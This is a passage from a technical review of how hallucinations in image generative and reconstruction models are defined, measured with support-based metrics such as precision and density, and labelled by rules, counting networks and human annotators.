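Their scenes come from simulators covering 210 tasks, so the true next frames are available. They use two yes-or-no labels. A prediction is "scene divergent" if its pixel error is at least as large as the error from repeating the last known frame. Actions are "ignored" if replacing them with actions from other sequences raises the model's error by no more than about 10%.

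These criteria are easy to reproduce but fairly crude. The ball in Pong covers few pixels, so a prediction could teleport the ball and still beat a frozen frame by getting the paddles right. In a scene where little moves, even a good prediction may struggle to beat a frozen frame, and Hansen and Wang concede that this baseline can be surprisingly strong. An action with little immediate effect will also look ignored, even if the model handles it correctly.

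### Support given the input

One way to reconcile the input-based view with the support definition is to extend what Zheng and colleagues do with prompts to any input, and replace the data distribution with the distribution of images given the input. A sample is then a hallucination if it lies outside the support of this conditional distribution. By Bayes' rule,

*p*(*x* | *y*) is proportional to *p*(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*x*)

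so an image has to pass two tests. It must be a possible image, and it must be able to produce the measurement. In the two-pixel example with *y* = 1, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) pass both. The picture (1, 1) doesn't fit the measurement, and (0.5, 0.5) fits it but isn't a possible picture, because every real pixel is 0 or 1.

This definition also applies to unconditional generators. With no input, the conditional distribution is just the data distribution, so a six-fingered hand is still a hallucination. The definition also covers errors that a comparison with the measurement would miss. *Beyond Best-of-$k$* (2026) discusses reconstructing faces from the strengths of their spatial frequencies, which are identical for a face and its upside-down copy. An upside-down face therefore fits the measurement perfectly, but it lies outside the conditional support if all the faces in the data are upright.

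If the noise is Gaussian, any image could produce any measurement, so *p*(*y* | *x*) is never zero and conditioning on the measurement excludes no image in the original support. Iagaru and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the noise stays below a fixed limit. They call the images that pass both tests the feasible set. Without such a limit, the definition needs a probability cut-off, with the difficulties that involves.

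### Images that fit the measurement but are false

Even with no noise, the conditional support contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one of them is true of the patient. If the two are equally likely, a perfect sampler of the conditional distribution picks the wrong one half the time. Its hallucination rate is zero if a hallucination is defined as an output outside the conditional support, and 50% if it is defined as an output that is false of the patient.

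*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for making artificial hallucinations with known labels, calls errors that contradict the measurement intrinsic and errors that are consistent with it extrinsic. A consistency check can find intrinsic hallucinations, but finding extrinsic ones requires the true image or other knowledge. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) takes a related distinction from *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025). Factual hallucinations contradict the patient's anatomy, while faithfulness hallucinations depart from the spatial context of the input. In nuclear medicine, a radiologist might mistake either for a sign that cancer has spread.

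Iagaru and colleagues say that a method hallucinates when it transfers a false detail into the reconstruction and the resulting image still belongs to the set of realistic images, which they equate with the support. Aithal and colleagues require a hallucination to lie outside the support. A six-fingered hand that resembles no training image is therefore a hallucination only under Aithal and colleagues' definition, while an invented tumour that looks like a real one is a hallucination only under Iagaru and colleagues' definition.

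For methods whose reconstructions fit the measurement, Iagaru and colleagues prove that adding the false detail to the true image changes the noise-free measurement by at most twice the noise limit. They also derive limits from the diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between any two images in it:

- A realistic reconstruction that fits the measurement can't be farther from the truth than the diameter.
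- If such a method always gives nearly the same answer for a measurement, it will hallucinate details of up to almost half the diameter for some possible true image.

The second limit depends only on the possible images, the scanner and the noise, so a better reconstruction method can't remove it, but a more informative scan can do so by shrinking the feasible set. Iagaru and colleagues estimate the set's diameter by searching a dataset for images that fit the same measurement. Their approach doesn't require the patient's true image, but the estimate can be too low because a finite dataset may not include the feasible images that differ most from each other.

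In the two-pixel example, the diameter is √2, or about 1.41. A method that always puts the lesion on the left is right for some patients and off by 1.41 for the rest. The blurry average (0.5, 0.5) is off by 0.71 for every patient, but it doesn't look like a real picture. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this trade-off. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the error and shows that perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem.

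The conditional support also depends on whose images define it. If the data come only from healthy people, the support contains no images with tumours, whatever the scanner measures. If a patient has a tumour that the scanner barely detects, a tumour-free reconstruction can then lie inside the conditional support while the true image lies outside it.

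## Telling an error from a valid new image

A definition of hallucination has to separate new images that are errors from new images that are valid. Defining a hallucination as any sample outside the support of the training set doesn't do this. The support of a finite training set contains only the training images, so every generated image that wasn't a copy of one would count as a hallucination.

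### A withheld combination

Suppose someone removes one of the eight valid combinations from Simple Shapes, the triangle and pentagon without a square, and trains a model on the other seven. The model then generates the missing combination anyway. Whether this is a hallucination depends on the standard:

| Generated picture | Training set | Data distribution without the combination | Rule "at most one of each shape" |
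|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a training picture | valid | valid | valid |
| Triangle and square at a new pair of heights | hallucination | valid | valid |
| Triangle and pentagon without a square | hallucination | hallucination | valid |
| Two squares | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |

The missing combination is as much a hallucination as the two squares under the support definition, because both have a probability of exactly zero. But it is a success under the rule, because the model correctly combined two shapes it had never seen together on their own.

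The training pictures are not enough to determine which standard is right. All seven remaining combinations fit the rule "at most one of each shape", but they also fit "at most one of each shape, and never a triangle and a pentagon without a square". A rule like the longer one can be justified, even if it sounds contrived. For example, a traffic light's three lamps also have eight possible combinations, and red and green without amber is missing for a good reason.

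The size of the training set gives some indication of whether a combination is missing by chance. Each combination normally makes up an eighth of the pictures, so a random set of 20 would lack a particular one about 7% of the time. For a set of 5,000, the chance is about 10⁻²⁹⁰, so something must have excluded the combination, either a real rule or an accident of how someone collected the data. In Bhosale and colleagues' dataset of 190,000 chessboards, a position's absence is almost no evidence that it is invalid, because nearly all of the roughly 10⁴⁴ valid positions are missing.

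Even the intended rule can vary. Bhosale and colleagues count a missing shape as a hallucination in their own shapes data. By that rule, an image with a triangle and a pentagon but no square would be an error even if the training set contained many such images.

### Memorized, generalized and hallucinated samples

Bhosale and colleagues build the distinction between copying and novelty into their definitions. They use two thresholds, ε for the data density and δ for the distance to the nearest training example, and sort generated samples into three groups:

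- A hallucinated sample has a data density of at most ε.
- A memorized sample has a higher density and lies within δ of a training example.
- A generalized sample has a higher density and lies farther than δ from every training example.

Every sample belongs to exactly one of three groups (hallucination, memorization or generalization), so if the hallucination rate falls, the rate of memorization, generalization or both must rise. Checking which rose is useful because a model can reach a hallucination rate of zero by copying its training images.

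The density test comes first, so a picture that adds a sixth finger to a training photograph counts as hallucinated rather than memorized, even if it is very close to the original.

The boundary between memorized and generalized samples depends on how close together the training data are. In the toy case with 50,000 training numbers, the harmless new draw 2.0137 typically has a training point within about four millionths of it. Unless δ is smaller than that, the draw counts as memorized, although nobody would say the model had copied anything.

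For chessboards, Bhosale and colleagues replace the distance with an exact match, so a valid board counts as memorized if the same position occurs in the training set. Of 190,000 boards from an ordinary diffusion model, 60,842 (32%) were both valid and new. Their method, which learns the variance of each denoising step and adds a score-sharpening penalty, raised this to 77,421 (41%). Learning the variance without the penalty gave 69,950, so more than half of the gain seems to come from learning the variance.

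"Valid" also has a limited meaning here, because their program checks only a position's structure. No practical algorithm can check whether legal moves lead to an arbitrary position. For example, a board with a white bishop in the centre and all eight white pawns on their starting squares could pass the program's checks and count as a generalization, even though the bishop could not have got out past those pawns.

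If a rule reliably identifies errors, a model can learn from the new pictures that pass it. Bhosale and colleagues trained a model on 90,000 pictures of four playing cards, then used it to generate 15,000 more. They discarded the pictures that broke a rule, for instance because the number of symbols didn't match the card's value, added the rest to the training set and retrained the model from scratch. The hallucination rate fell from 7.98% in the first round to 1.07% in the sixth. When Aithal and colleagues retrained a model on unfiltered samples, the errors accumulated. Part of the improvement in the card experiment may come from having more data, since on pictures of shapes the ordinary model's hallucination rate was 90% with a quarter of the training set and 30% with all of it.

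### Blends that people want

Some new pictures are blends of old ones. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* describes a method meant to suppress only the unwanted blends and keep others, such as in-between skin tones. The user lists the classes that shouldn't blend. At each denoising step, a classifier picks the listed class that best fits the noisy picture, and the sampler nudges the picture towards that class.

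To check that the nudge is selective, the researchers used pictures that should contain only one kind of shape. A second network compressed each picture into ten numbers, including one that controlled which shape appeared on the left and another that controlled the position of the shape on the right. In a test that started from a faulty picture with two kinds of shape, guidance sharpened the score along the number for kind of shape but had no effect along the number for position. With 25 denoising steps, guidance removed 74% of the hallucinations on this dataset, 73% on the version of Simple Shapes and 45% on hands.

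These are large reductions, but the method relies on the user's list to distinguish good blends from bad ones. If the list leaves out the combination of triangle and pentagon, guidance will tend to push it towards a combination that is listed. To prevent this, the user would have to train the classifier on examples of the missing combination, and the training set has none.

### One mechanism for new pictures and extra limbs

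Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, use a feedback loop to explain why the exact score of a training set leads only to copies. The closer a noisy picture gets to one training picture, the more strongly that picture attracts it, until a single training picture wins. They then derive the best possible score for a network with two limitations that are common in convolutional networks:

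- Locality means that the output at each pixel depends only on a small patch around it.
- Translation equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network can't tell where in the picture a patch is.

With these limitations, each pixel's value moves towards the values at the centres of the training patches that best match the patch around it. Distant parts of the picture can therefore follow different training pictures, producing a mosaic.

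Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. A generated picture can have any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide qualify, because six of the nine pixels in each patch share the central pixel's colour, but stripes one pixel wide do not. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

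Kamb and Ganguli describe this as creativity. But both training pictures also follow the rule "one colour per picture", and by that rule every striped picture is a hallucination. The mathematics explains how the stripes arise, but not whether they are desirable.

The theory also predicts the outputs of real networks. Kamb and Ganguli calibrated the patch size at each stage of generation to trained networks, then ran both the theory and the networks from the same starting noise. On four datasets of small images, the theory explained about 94% to 96% of the variation in a typical output of the best-matching network. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on this theory to look for a simpler description in which the training data enter through only a few parameters.

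More importantly for hallucination, the theory reproduces individual errors. When generating pictures of clothing, both the theory and the trained networks produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in generation, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so one part of the picture turns into a sleeve without any information about how many sleeves are elsewhere.

The same reasoning would explain both kinds of new picture in Simple Shapes. If the top of the middle column follows one training picture and the bottom follows another, the result can have two squares. If the left column follows one training picture and the right column follows another, the result can be a triangle and a pentagon without a square. In both cases, every small patch looks like a training patch. Reducing the mechanism uniformly would therefore remove valid combinations as well as invalid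 ones.

The theory is less accurate for networks with attention layers, which combine information from the whole picture. It explained about 77% of the variation in a typical output of one such network, compared with 48% for a theory of pure copying. Attention often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic, which suggests that some information from the whole picture can remove errors while keeping the image new.

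Sobieski and colleagues look for signs of hallucination by regenerating a picture 32 times with slightly different starting noise and measuring how much the results vary. The variation may be large because the model exaggerates a real difference between hands, such as pose, or because it varies something that should be fixed, such as the number of fingers. On 128 generated hands, an estimate of the number of independent directions of variation separated good hands from bad ones better than the total amount of variation did. This supports the idea that hallucinations involve extra, invented directions. However, the number of directions doesn't show which ones are legitimate. Two squares that can each move up and down have as many ways to vary as a triangle and a pentagon, so in Simple Shapes the count might not separate the error from the valid new picture.

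### Estimating the support from samples

If nobody can write down the rule, one option is to estimate the support from real examples, with enough slack to let in new pictures. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, do this as follows:

1. Run all the real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network and record 4,096 of its internal numbers, called features, for each picture.
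2. For each real picture, find its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other real pictures, using the distance between their features.
3. Draw a ball around each real picture that just reaches that neighbour.
4. Count a generated picture as inside the support if it falls in at least one ball.

Precision here means the share of generated pictures that fall inside the support, which is different from a detector's precision. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside balls built the same way around the generated ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues normally use *k* = 3 and 50,000 pictures of each kind.

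A small example uses the numbers 1.00, 1.04, 1.10, 2.00, 2.03 and 2.08 as the real data, with *k* = 2. The second-nearest neighbour of 1.04 is 1.10, so the ball around 1.04 has a radius of 0.06. The six balls cover the ranges from 0.90 to 1.20 and from 1.92 to 2.16. If a model generates 1.02, 1.15, 1.50 and 2.05, the method correctly accepts the three new numbers inside these ranges and rejects 1.50, which lies between the modes. Precision is therefore 75%.

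With *k* = 3, it fails because each clump has only three members, so every number's third-nearest neighbour is in the other clump. The balls then cover everything from 0 to 3.06, so 1.50 counts as valid. The same will happen to any isolated mode with *k* or fewer examples.

A more basic limitation of distance is that no radius admits a valid new picture and excludes an error if both are equally far from the training picture. With squares of 10 by 10 pixels, adding a second square to a Simple Shapes picture produces an error at a pixel distance of 10 from the original. Deleting the square from a picture with all three shapes produces the withheld combination, which is valid, at the same distance. If a training picture's ball reaches a neighbour whose square is one pixel higher, the ball's radius is about 4.5, which excludes both new pictures. If the neighbour's square is five pixels higher,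 the radius is 10, which includes both.

Features could help, but only if they capture how many squares there are. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that their chosen features worked considerably better than ones that keep more spatial detail, presumably because the chosen features depend less on the exact spatial arrangement. A limited set of real pictures rarely contains a near-exact match for a new arrangement, so a method that requires one would reject too many new pictures. But the number of fingers on a hand is also a matter of spatial arrangement, so features tolerant enough to accept new pictures may miss an extra finger.

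Precision also can't distinguish new pictures from copies. Every training picture is at the centre of its own ball, so a model that only copies has a precision of 100%. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) constructs an extreme generator that returns only the two training pictures that are farthest apart. Its precision is perfect, and the balls around the two pictures are so large that its recall is almost perfect too. *CADMA* (2026) still reports a related problem, that generators with similar recall can lack diversity in quite different ways.

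### Outliers and later variants

A single odd training point can move the estimated boundary a long way. If the small example also contains a real number at 1.40, that number's second-nearest neighbour is 1.04, so its ball stretches from 1.04 to 1.76. This ball contains the generated number 1.50, so precision rises from 75% to 100%.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure to reduce this effect. The measure is called density, but it differs from the density of a distribution. It counts how many balls around real samples contain each generated sample, divides by *k*, and averages over the generated samples. With the outlier, 1.50 lies in one ball and scores 0.5, while 1.02 lies in three and scores 1.5.

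If the generator is perfect, the expected value of density is exactly 1. When we rank the other *N* − 1 real samples and one generated sample by their distance from a given real sample, the generated sample is equally likely to have any of the *N* ranks, so it falls in that real sample's ball with probability *k*/*N*. It therefore falls in *k* of the *N* balls on average, and dividing by *k* gives 1. The expected value of precision has no such simple formula. Naeem and colleagues pair density with coverage, the share of real samples whose ball contains at least one generated sample. Coverage is low when the generator misses much of the variety in the real data.

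But density can hide errors, because well-placed samples can score more than 1. In the example with the outlier, the four samples score 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5, and average 1.125, even though one of the four samples lies in the gap. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) limit each sample's score to 1 and each ball's radius to the median radius. The outlier's radius then shrinks from 0.36 to 0.08, and its ball no longer reaches 1.50.

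Alpha-precision, which Alaa and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates regions that hold chosen shares of the real data and measures how many generated samples fall inside them. These regions are much like the smallest-volume regions that contain a given share of the probability. The method doesn't rely on nearest neighbours. An integrated version combines the results for different shares.

All these measures summarize a set of pictures, and *Rarity Score* (2022) points out that precision and recall are hard to apply to a single picture. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues define a realism score for individual pictures. For each real picture, they divide the radius of its ball by its distance to the generated picture, then take the largest result. A score of at least 1 means that the generated picture is inside at least one ball.

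With the outlier included, 1.50 would get a realism score of 3.6, higher than the 2.7 for 2.05, even though 2.05 is in the middle of a clump. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues anticipated this kind of error, so they keep only the balls whose radius is below the median. This lowers the score of 1.50 to 0.13, but it also lowers the score of 1.15 from 2 to 0.55. They acknowledge that the pruned estimate is overconservative. An unusual but valid picture is likely to be near the edge of the data, so it is particularly at risk of getting too low a score after pruning.

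### What else moves the boundary

In the most telling test, Naeem and colleagues simulated a perfect generator by drawing "real" and "generated" samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution. Precision was only 0.68, so if every sample outside the balls counted as a hallucination, the perfect generator would have a hallucination rate of 32%. Density was 1.06, much closer to its ideal value, but an accurate average over a set doesn't show that each sample was judged correctly.

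The size of the dataset also matters, though researchers disagree about how much. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the number of samples affected their metric only weakly. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, found that all the metrics they tested depended on it, many of them even at around 10,000 samples. Their test used artificial distributions, so it doesn't refute the result on photographs, but it means we can't assume that the boundary between errors and valid new images has stopped changing as samples are added.

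Changing the features can have a larger effect. When Naeem and colleagues evaluated the same good-quality generated digits with two sets of features, density was 0.047 with features from a network trained on photographs and 0.491 with random features from a smaller, untrained network. They recommend random features when the data look very different from ordinary photographs, but anyone who chooses features because they give a sensible score must already know how good the pictures are.

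High dimension creates a subtler problem, which *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) traces to hubs. A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others, and an antihub is among the nearest neighbours of no other point. For a bell curve in many dimensions, the squared distance between two draws is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre, so a draw slightly closer to the centre than usual is relatively close to almost every other draw. The problem comes from how density varies across the distribution, so collecting more data doesn't remove it.

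Hubs can make a bad sample score well, and a generated sample near an antihub can get no credit however good it is. Salvy and colleagues demonstrate the false acceptances with real and generated samples that never overlap. Every standard metric should therefore be zero, but all of them rise above zero in high dimensions. Their correction rescales distances to even out how close real points are to their neighbours, and the scores then stay at zero. They also report better agreement with human assessments. The correction is promising, but it can't recover image information that was lost when the features were extracted.

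Räisä and colleagues give the broadest assessment. They tested six metrics of realism on artificial data, with 30 pass-or-fail criteria for each. Precision passed 11, integrated alpha-precision also passed 11, and density did best with 18. Some results bear directly on hallucination:

- Precision and density both responded sensibly when the generator invented new modes.
- All six metrics failed to respond properly when the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others.
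- In 64 dimensions, an integrated alpha-precision of about 0.5 was the best achievable value in several tests, while in fewer dimensions the same value indicated bad data.

The failure when only one dimension differs is the most worrying, because a six-fingered hand is also normal in almost every respect. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. They concede that an imperfect metric can still be useful and that artificial tests leave out much of the complexity of real data, but argue that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to do better in complicated ones.

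Repeating an evaluation won't reveal these problems, because a misplaced boundary will give nearly the same wrong answer with each new batch of generated pictures. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a precision of 0.485 on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of only about 0.003. The real pictures were the same every time, and so were the balls around them.

In theory, precision depends only on the support, and *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) notes that very different distributions with the same support can have perfect precision and recall. In practice, *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) found that precision computed with nearest-neighbour balls also reacts to such differences in frequency. A low precision therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the generator has produced images outside the support.

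### In place of a human label

*Dynamic Guidance* and Bhosale and colleagues use precision on ImageNet as a substitute for a hallucination rate, which treats every image outside the estimated support as an error. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) likewise describes samples outside the real support as potential "model hallucination". With the CLIP network's features, Bhosale and colleagues' penalty raised precision from 0.56 to 0.68. If every image outside the estimated support were an error, hallucinations would have fallen from 44% to 32% of the pictures. But we cannot tell how many of those pictures were errors without knowing how many fresh real photographs would also fall outside the estimated support.

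Precision can also rise because a generator's images have become less varied. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues restricted a face generator until its images had no variety, it had high precision and a recall of zero. Bhosale and colleagues infer that Dynamic Guidance has lost modes, because it has a precision of 0.75 but a recall of only 0.23 in their comparison. However, they took those figures from the Dynamic Guidance paper, which used a different underlying model from theirs and reports no significant loss of recall against its own baseline. That model may therefore already have had low recall before the guidance was applied.

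Bhosale and colleagues require that a labelling procedure flag no real samples, which suggests a better test. Training pictures pass automatically because each is inside its own ball, so the test needs real pictures that weren't used to draw the balls. It also needs generated pictures with known errors, such as six-fingered hands. If the balls exclude many of the new real hands or include many of the six-fingered ones, they can't be used to label hands.

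On the present evidence, a nearest-neighbour estimate can help compare versions of one model if the features, real pictures and sample sizes stay fixed and recall doesn't fall. It can probably also identify gross failures, since the pictures with the lowest realism scores in Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' tests often had objects distorted beyond recognition. It can't yet replace a person who checks details such as the number of fingers. For the triangle and pentagon without a square, even a perfect estimate of the support would only confirm that the combination was missing from the data, and someone would still have to decide whether it was allowed.

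## How generated samples are labelled

Researchers must label each generated sample before they can report a hallucination rate. They do this by applying a known rule, using a trained network, asking people, or inserting the hallucination themselves. The label is always narrower than "hallucination", and it fits some definitions better than others.

| Source of the label | Record for each sample | Definition it stands in for |
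|---|---|---|
| Rule for bell curves | distance from the nearest mode | low probability |
| Rule for simple shapes | number or position of the shapes | outside the support |
| Trained networks | fit for counting or not, number of fingertips | broken structural rule |
| People | yes or no, or a type of fault | broken structural rule, often unwritten |
| Deliberate construction | place and type of the inserted error | conflict with the measurement or the true image |

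### Three rules for the same shapes

Labelling samples by known rules works best for data drawn from bell curves, because each sample is only one or two numbers and a program can label it once someone has chosen a cut-off. Pictures are harder to label, even when a short program made the training data. The code behind Simple Shapes determines which pictures are possible, but someone has to turn that code into a rule and find the shapes in each generated picture.

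Three papers have published rules for pictures of this kind:

- Aithal and colleagues call a picture a hallucination if it contains more than one shape of the same type.
- Sobieski and colleagues call it a hallucination if a shape is in the wrong column or if there are more than three shapes.
- Fu and colleagues call it a hallucination if it contains more than one shape of the same type or no shapes at all.

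These rules disagree about some very simple pictures:

| Generated picture | Aithal and colleagues | Sobieski and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Simple Shapes code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles in the left column, nothing else | hallucination | valid | hallucination | never draws it |
| One triangle in the middle column, nothing else | valid | hallucination | valid | never draws it |
| Empty picture | valid | valid | hallucination | draws it one time in eight |

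No rule gets all three right. The first ignores position, and the second ignores repetition as long as the total is three or below. Fu and colleagues wrote their rule for their ToyShape data, where every picture has at least one shape, so an empty picture is an error. But if the rule were applied to Simple Shapes, a perfect generator would have a hallucination rate of 12.5%.

The choice of rule could have a large effect on a published rate. Suppose a model generates 1,000 pictures. Fifty have two triangles in the left column and nothing else, 20 have a single shape in the wrong column, 125 are empty, and the rest are fine. The hallucination rate is 5% under the first rule, 2% under the second, 17.5% under the third, and 7% under the rule in the code.

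Together, the bans on repeated and misplaced shapes would give the right answer for all three pictures in the table, but the labeller would still have to judge malformed shapes.

Labellers may also not follow the published rule. Sobieski and colleagues had people label the shapes by eye after showing them 128 real pictures. None of those pictures had a repeated triangle, so a labeller might well mark two triangles as an error, whatever the rule says. Their hallucination rate for ordinary sampling on these shapes was 25.8%, compared with about 5% for Aithal and colleagues. The two groups also used different networks and numbers of sampling steps, so nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the gap comes from the labels.

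### Networks that count

Fu and colleagues generated thousands of pictures for every sampler setting they tested, far too many to label by hand. For the shapes, they trained an image-recognition network on more than 400,000 pictures with zero to three shapes of each type, so the training data included wrong counts as well as right ones. The network counted correctly in over 99.9% of generated pictures. The lowest hallucination rate they measured on this dataset was 0.63%, so even at that rate the network's mistakes are a fairly small part of the total.

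Labelling the generated hands required two networks. One was trained on 2,500 annotated generated pictures to classify whether a hand is clear enough to count, and the other on 2,000 generated pictures with marked fingertips to locate the fingertips.

Three annotators then checked 500 randomly chosen pictures. By their judgement, the quality network was over 96% accurate and the fingertip counter over 99%.

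About 11% to 16% of the hands had a wrong count, depending on the sampler. The counter's error rate is below 1%, so its mistakes can't explain most of these wrong counts, but they could still distort comparisons between settings that differ by only about one percentage point.

The quality network's figure is harder to interpret because the network rejected only 2.4% of the hands with the best sampler, and its possible error rate is almost 4%. The true share of unusable hands could therefore be quite different from 2.4%. The large drop from 18.1% with the worst sampler is much more reliable, because an error of a few percentage points wouldn't eliminate it.

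Overall accuracy also does not show which mistakes a network makes. If 50 of the 500 checked hands were unusable, a network that accepted every picture would be 90% accurate but detect no unusable hands. A network with 96% accuracy would make 20 mistakes, and if all of them were unusable hands that it accepted, it would catch only 30 of the 50. Ruling this out would require separate accuracy figures for usable and unusable hands.

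The labels also depend on the counter's settings. One setting discards possible fingertips detected with confidence below 0.3, and another controls when overlapping detections count as one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the counter fails on some rare pictures (fewer than 1%) with cracked fingers, unclear boundaries or floating fragments. Changing the settings could fix some of these failures but might make the counter worse on ordinary hands. They kept the same settings throughout, which is sensible for comparing samplers, but the counter may still make mistakes more often for some samplers than for others.

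They later used both networks on images of hands from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A labeller trained on one generator's mistakes may be less accurate on another's, so the human check would be worth repeating whenever the generator changes.

### Labelling hands and faces by eye

Aithal and colleagues labelled their generated images of hands themselves. They state that they labelled 130 pictures, but they report 88 with five fingers and 40 with missing or additional fingers, and their account of the test doesn't explain the other two. If both had the wrong number of fingers, the rate would rise only from 31% (40 of 128) to 32% (42 of 130). The gap would matter more if they had dropped the two pictures because they were hard to judge, since a labelling procedure needs to deal with difficult cases.

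The paper defines a hallucination as a sample outside the support of the data distribution, but its labels for hands record only whether there are five fingers. A five-fingered hand with a joint in the wrong place therefore counts as valid, even if no such hand appears in the data.

Tian, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RODS*, used a more detailed scheme. RODS is a sampling method that looks for unstable denoising steps and adjusts them. To evaluate it, they asked members of their lab to label the pictures, reasoning that the task needed no specialist knowledge. The labellers put each hand into one of seven categories:

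- normal
- extra fingers
- missing fingers
- incorrect finger structure
- abnormal palm
- multiple hands
- unrecognizable or implausible

"Incorrect finger structure" covers hands with the right number of fingers but implausible anatomy, which a finger count would miss. Recording the category also lets other researchers recalculate the rate under a different definition. For instance, someone interested only in finger counts could ignore the abnormal palms. If the labels were only yes or no, they would have to label everything again.

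For faces, Tian and colleagues had no such list, and the labellers relied on perception, common sense and visual plausibility. They marked 8 of 1,080 animal faces, 40 of 1,080 human faces and 169 of 900 hands as hallucinated. Elsewhere, the paper gives a rate of 19.4% for hands from ordinary sampling, which would be about 175 of 900. The paper also reports that RODS improved seven animal faces that the labellers hadn't marked. Perhaps those faces were only slightly ugly, but some may have been hallucinations that the labellers missed.

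### A blinded study with fixed positions

Sobieski and colleagues ran the most elaborate human study. They recruited two machine-learning researchers and explained what a structural hallucination is. For each dataset, the annotators first looked at 128 real images to learn its normal variety. They then viewed generated images in grids of six, with one image from each sampling method, all started from the same noise, and marked those with a structural hallucination. For hands and faces, they also picked the highest-quality images.

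The captions showed numbers instead of method names, so the study was blinded. However, each method stayed in the same position in every grid, though shuffling the positions would have taken almost no effort. If the picture in one position kept turning out better, an annotator could notice and begin to expect it. This could plausibly have happened with hands, where annotators chose the pictures from Intrinsic Quenching, the paper's own method, 68% of the time and those from each of the other methods about 40% of the time.

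Showing the pictures side by side, with every method starting from the same noise, makes small differences between methods easy to see. But it can also lead labellers to compare the pictures instead of giving each one a yes-or-no label. A slightly crooked finger might pass on its own but look wrong next to a straighter version of the same hand.

The annotators also worked fast. The stated numbers of grids add up to 3,200 (128 for hands, 1,024 each for human and animal faces, and 512 each for handwritten digits and shapes). Each annotator spent about eight hours on the task, or about nine seconds per grid and 1.5 seconds per picture. That is probably long enough to notice a sixth finger, but it seems short for subtle errors in a face, especially when the annotator also has to judge quality.

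Sobieski and colleagues chose the number of grids for each dataset in advance, based partly on how large their method's advantage looked to them. They wanted statistically significant results without overburdening the annotators. This meant that the datasets where the advantage was least obvious got the most labels.

Another problem is that the confidence intervals appear to be calculated as if the two labels for each image were independent. For ordinary sampling on hands, the published rate is 29.3%, with a 95% interval from 24.1% to 35.1%. This matches the interval for 256 independent labels, but there were only 128 hands, each labelled by two people. If the annotators always agreed, the second set of labels would add no information about the generator, and the interval should run from about 22% to 38%. If they agreed only partly, the correct interval lies between these two.

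For the shapes, the published intervals are consistent with 128 labels, although the stated number of starting points is 512. In a smaller test on Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, three annotators labelled 64 pictures, and the significance test did account for multiple labels per picture.

### When the annotators change

Sobieski and colleagues also varied the settings of Intrinsic Quenching one at a time to see how much each one mattered. This labelling covered 128 hands for each combination of settings, or 4,096 in all. Different people did most of it, and the paper warns that the rates therefore differ from those in the main results.

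The hallucination rates in the extra tests and the main study differ a lot. In the extra tests, the rate levelled off at around 30% for correction strengths between 0.05 and 0.2. The main study used a strength of 0.08 and otherwise the same settings, but its rate was 9.0%. If the true rate were 9%, a sample of 128 hands would contain about 12 hallucinations, and getting 38 by chance would be practically impossible.

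The newer annotators apparently gave corrected hands about the same hallucination rate as the original annotators gave uncorrected hands (29.3%). Comparing the two sets of labels directly would therefore suggest that the correction does nothing. Neither 9% nor 30% is the definitive hallucination rate of the method, but the main study's comparison is still meaningful because the same two people labelled both kinds of hands. The extra tests can also show which settings work better than others.

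One later test varied the number of noise samples and again used the main study's procedure, so its rates can be compared with the main results. They ranged from 9.0% with 32 noise samples to 13.5% with two.

### Agreement beyond chance

Sobieski and colleagues write that annotators still often disagree, but don't say how often. When hallucinations are rare, the obvious measure of agreement, the share of pictures that two annotators label the same way, can be high even if they hardly ever find hallucinations in the same pictures.

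Suppose two people look at the same 100 hands and each marks ten as hallucinated, but only four hands are on both lists. They agree on those four and on the 84 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 88%. That isn't much better than chance. If each had picked ten hands at random, they would on average have both marked one hand and both left 81 unmarked, for an agreement of 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

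κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement is 88% and chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the two people had each marked 50 of the 100 hands, with 44 in common, raw agreement would still be 88%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.76.

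Kappa depends on how many pictures the annotators mark as hallucinated, so it is hard to compare between a dataset with many hallucinations and one with few. It also doesn't measure whether the annotators are right, since two people can share a mistaken idea of what a hand looks like. The most useful thing to publish is the table used to calculate kappa, which counts the pictures marked by both annotators, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither.

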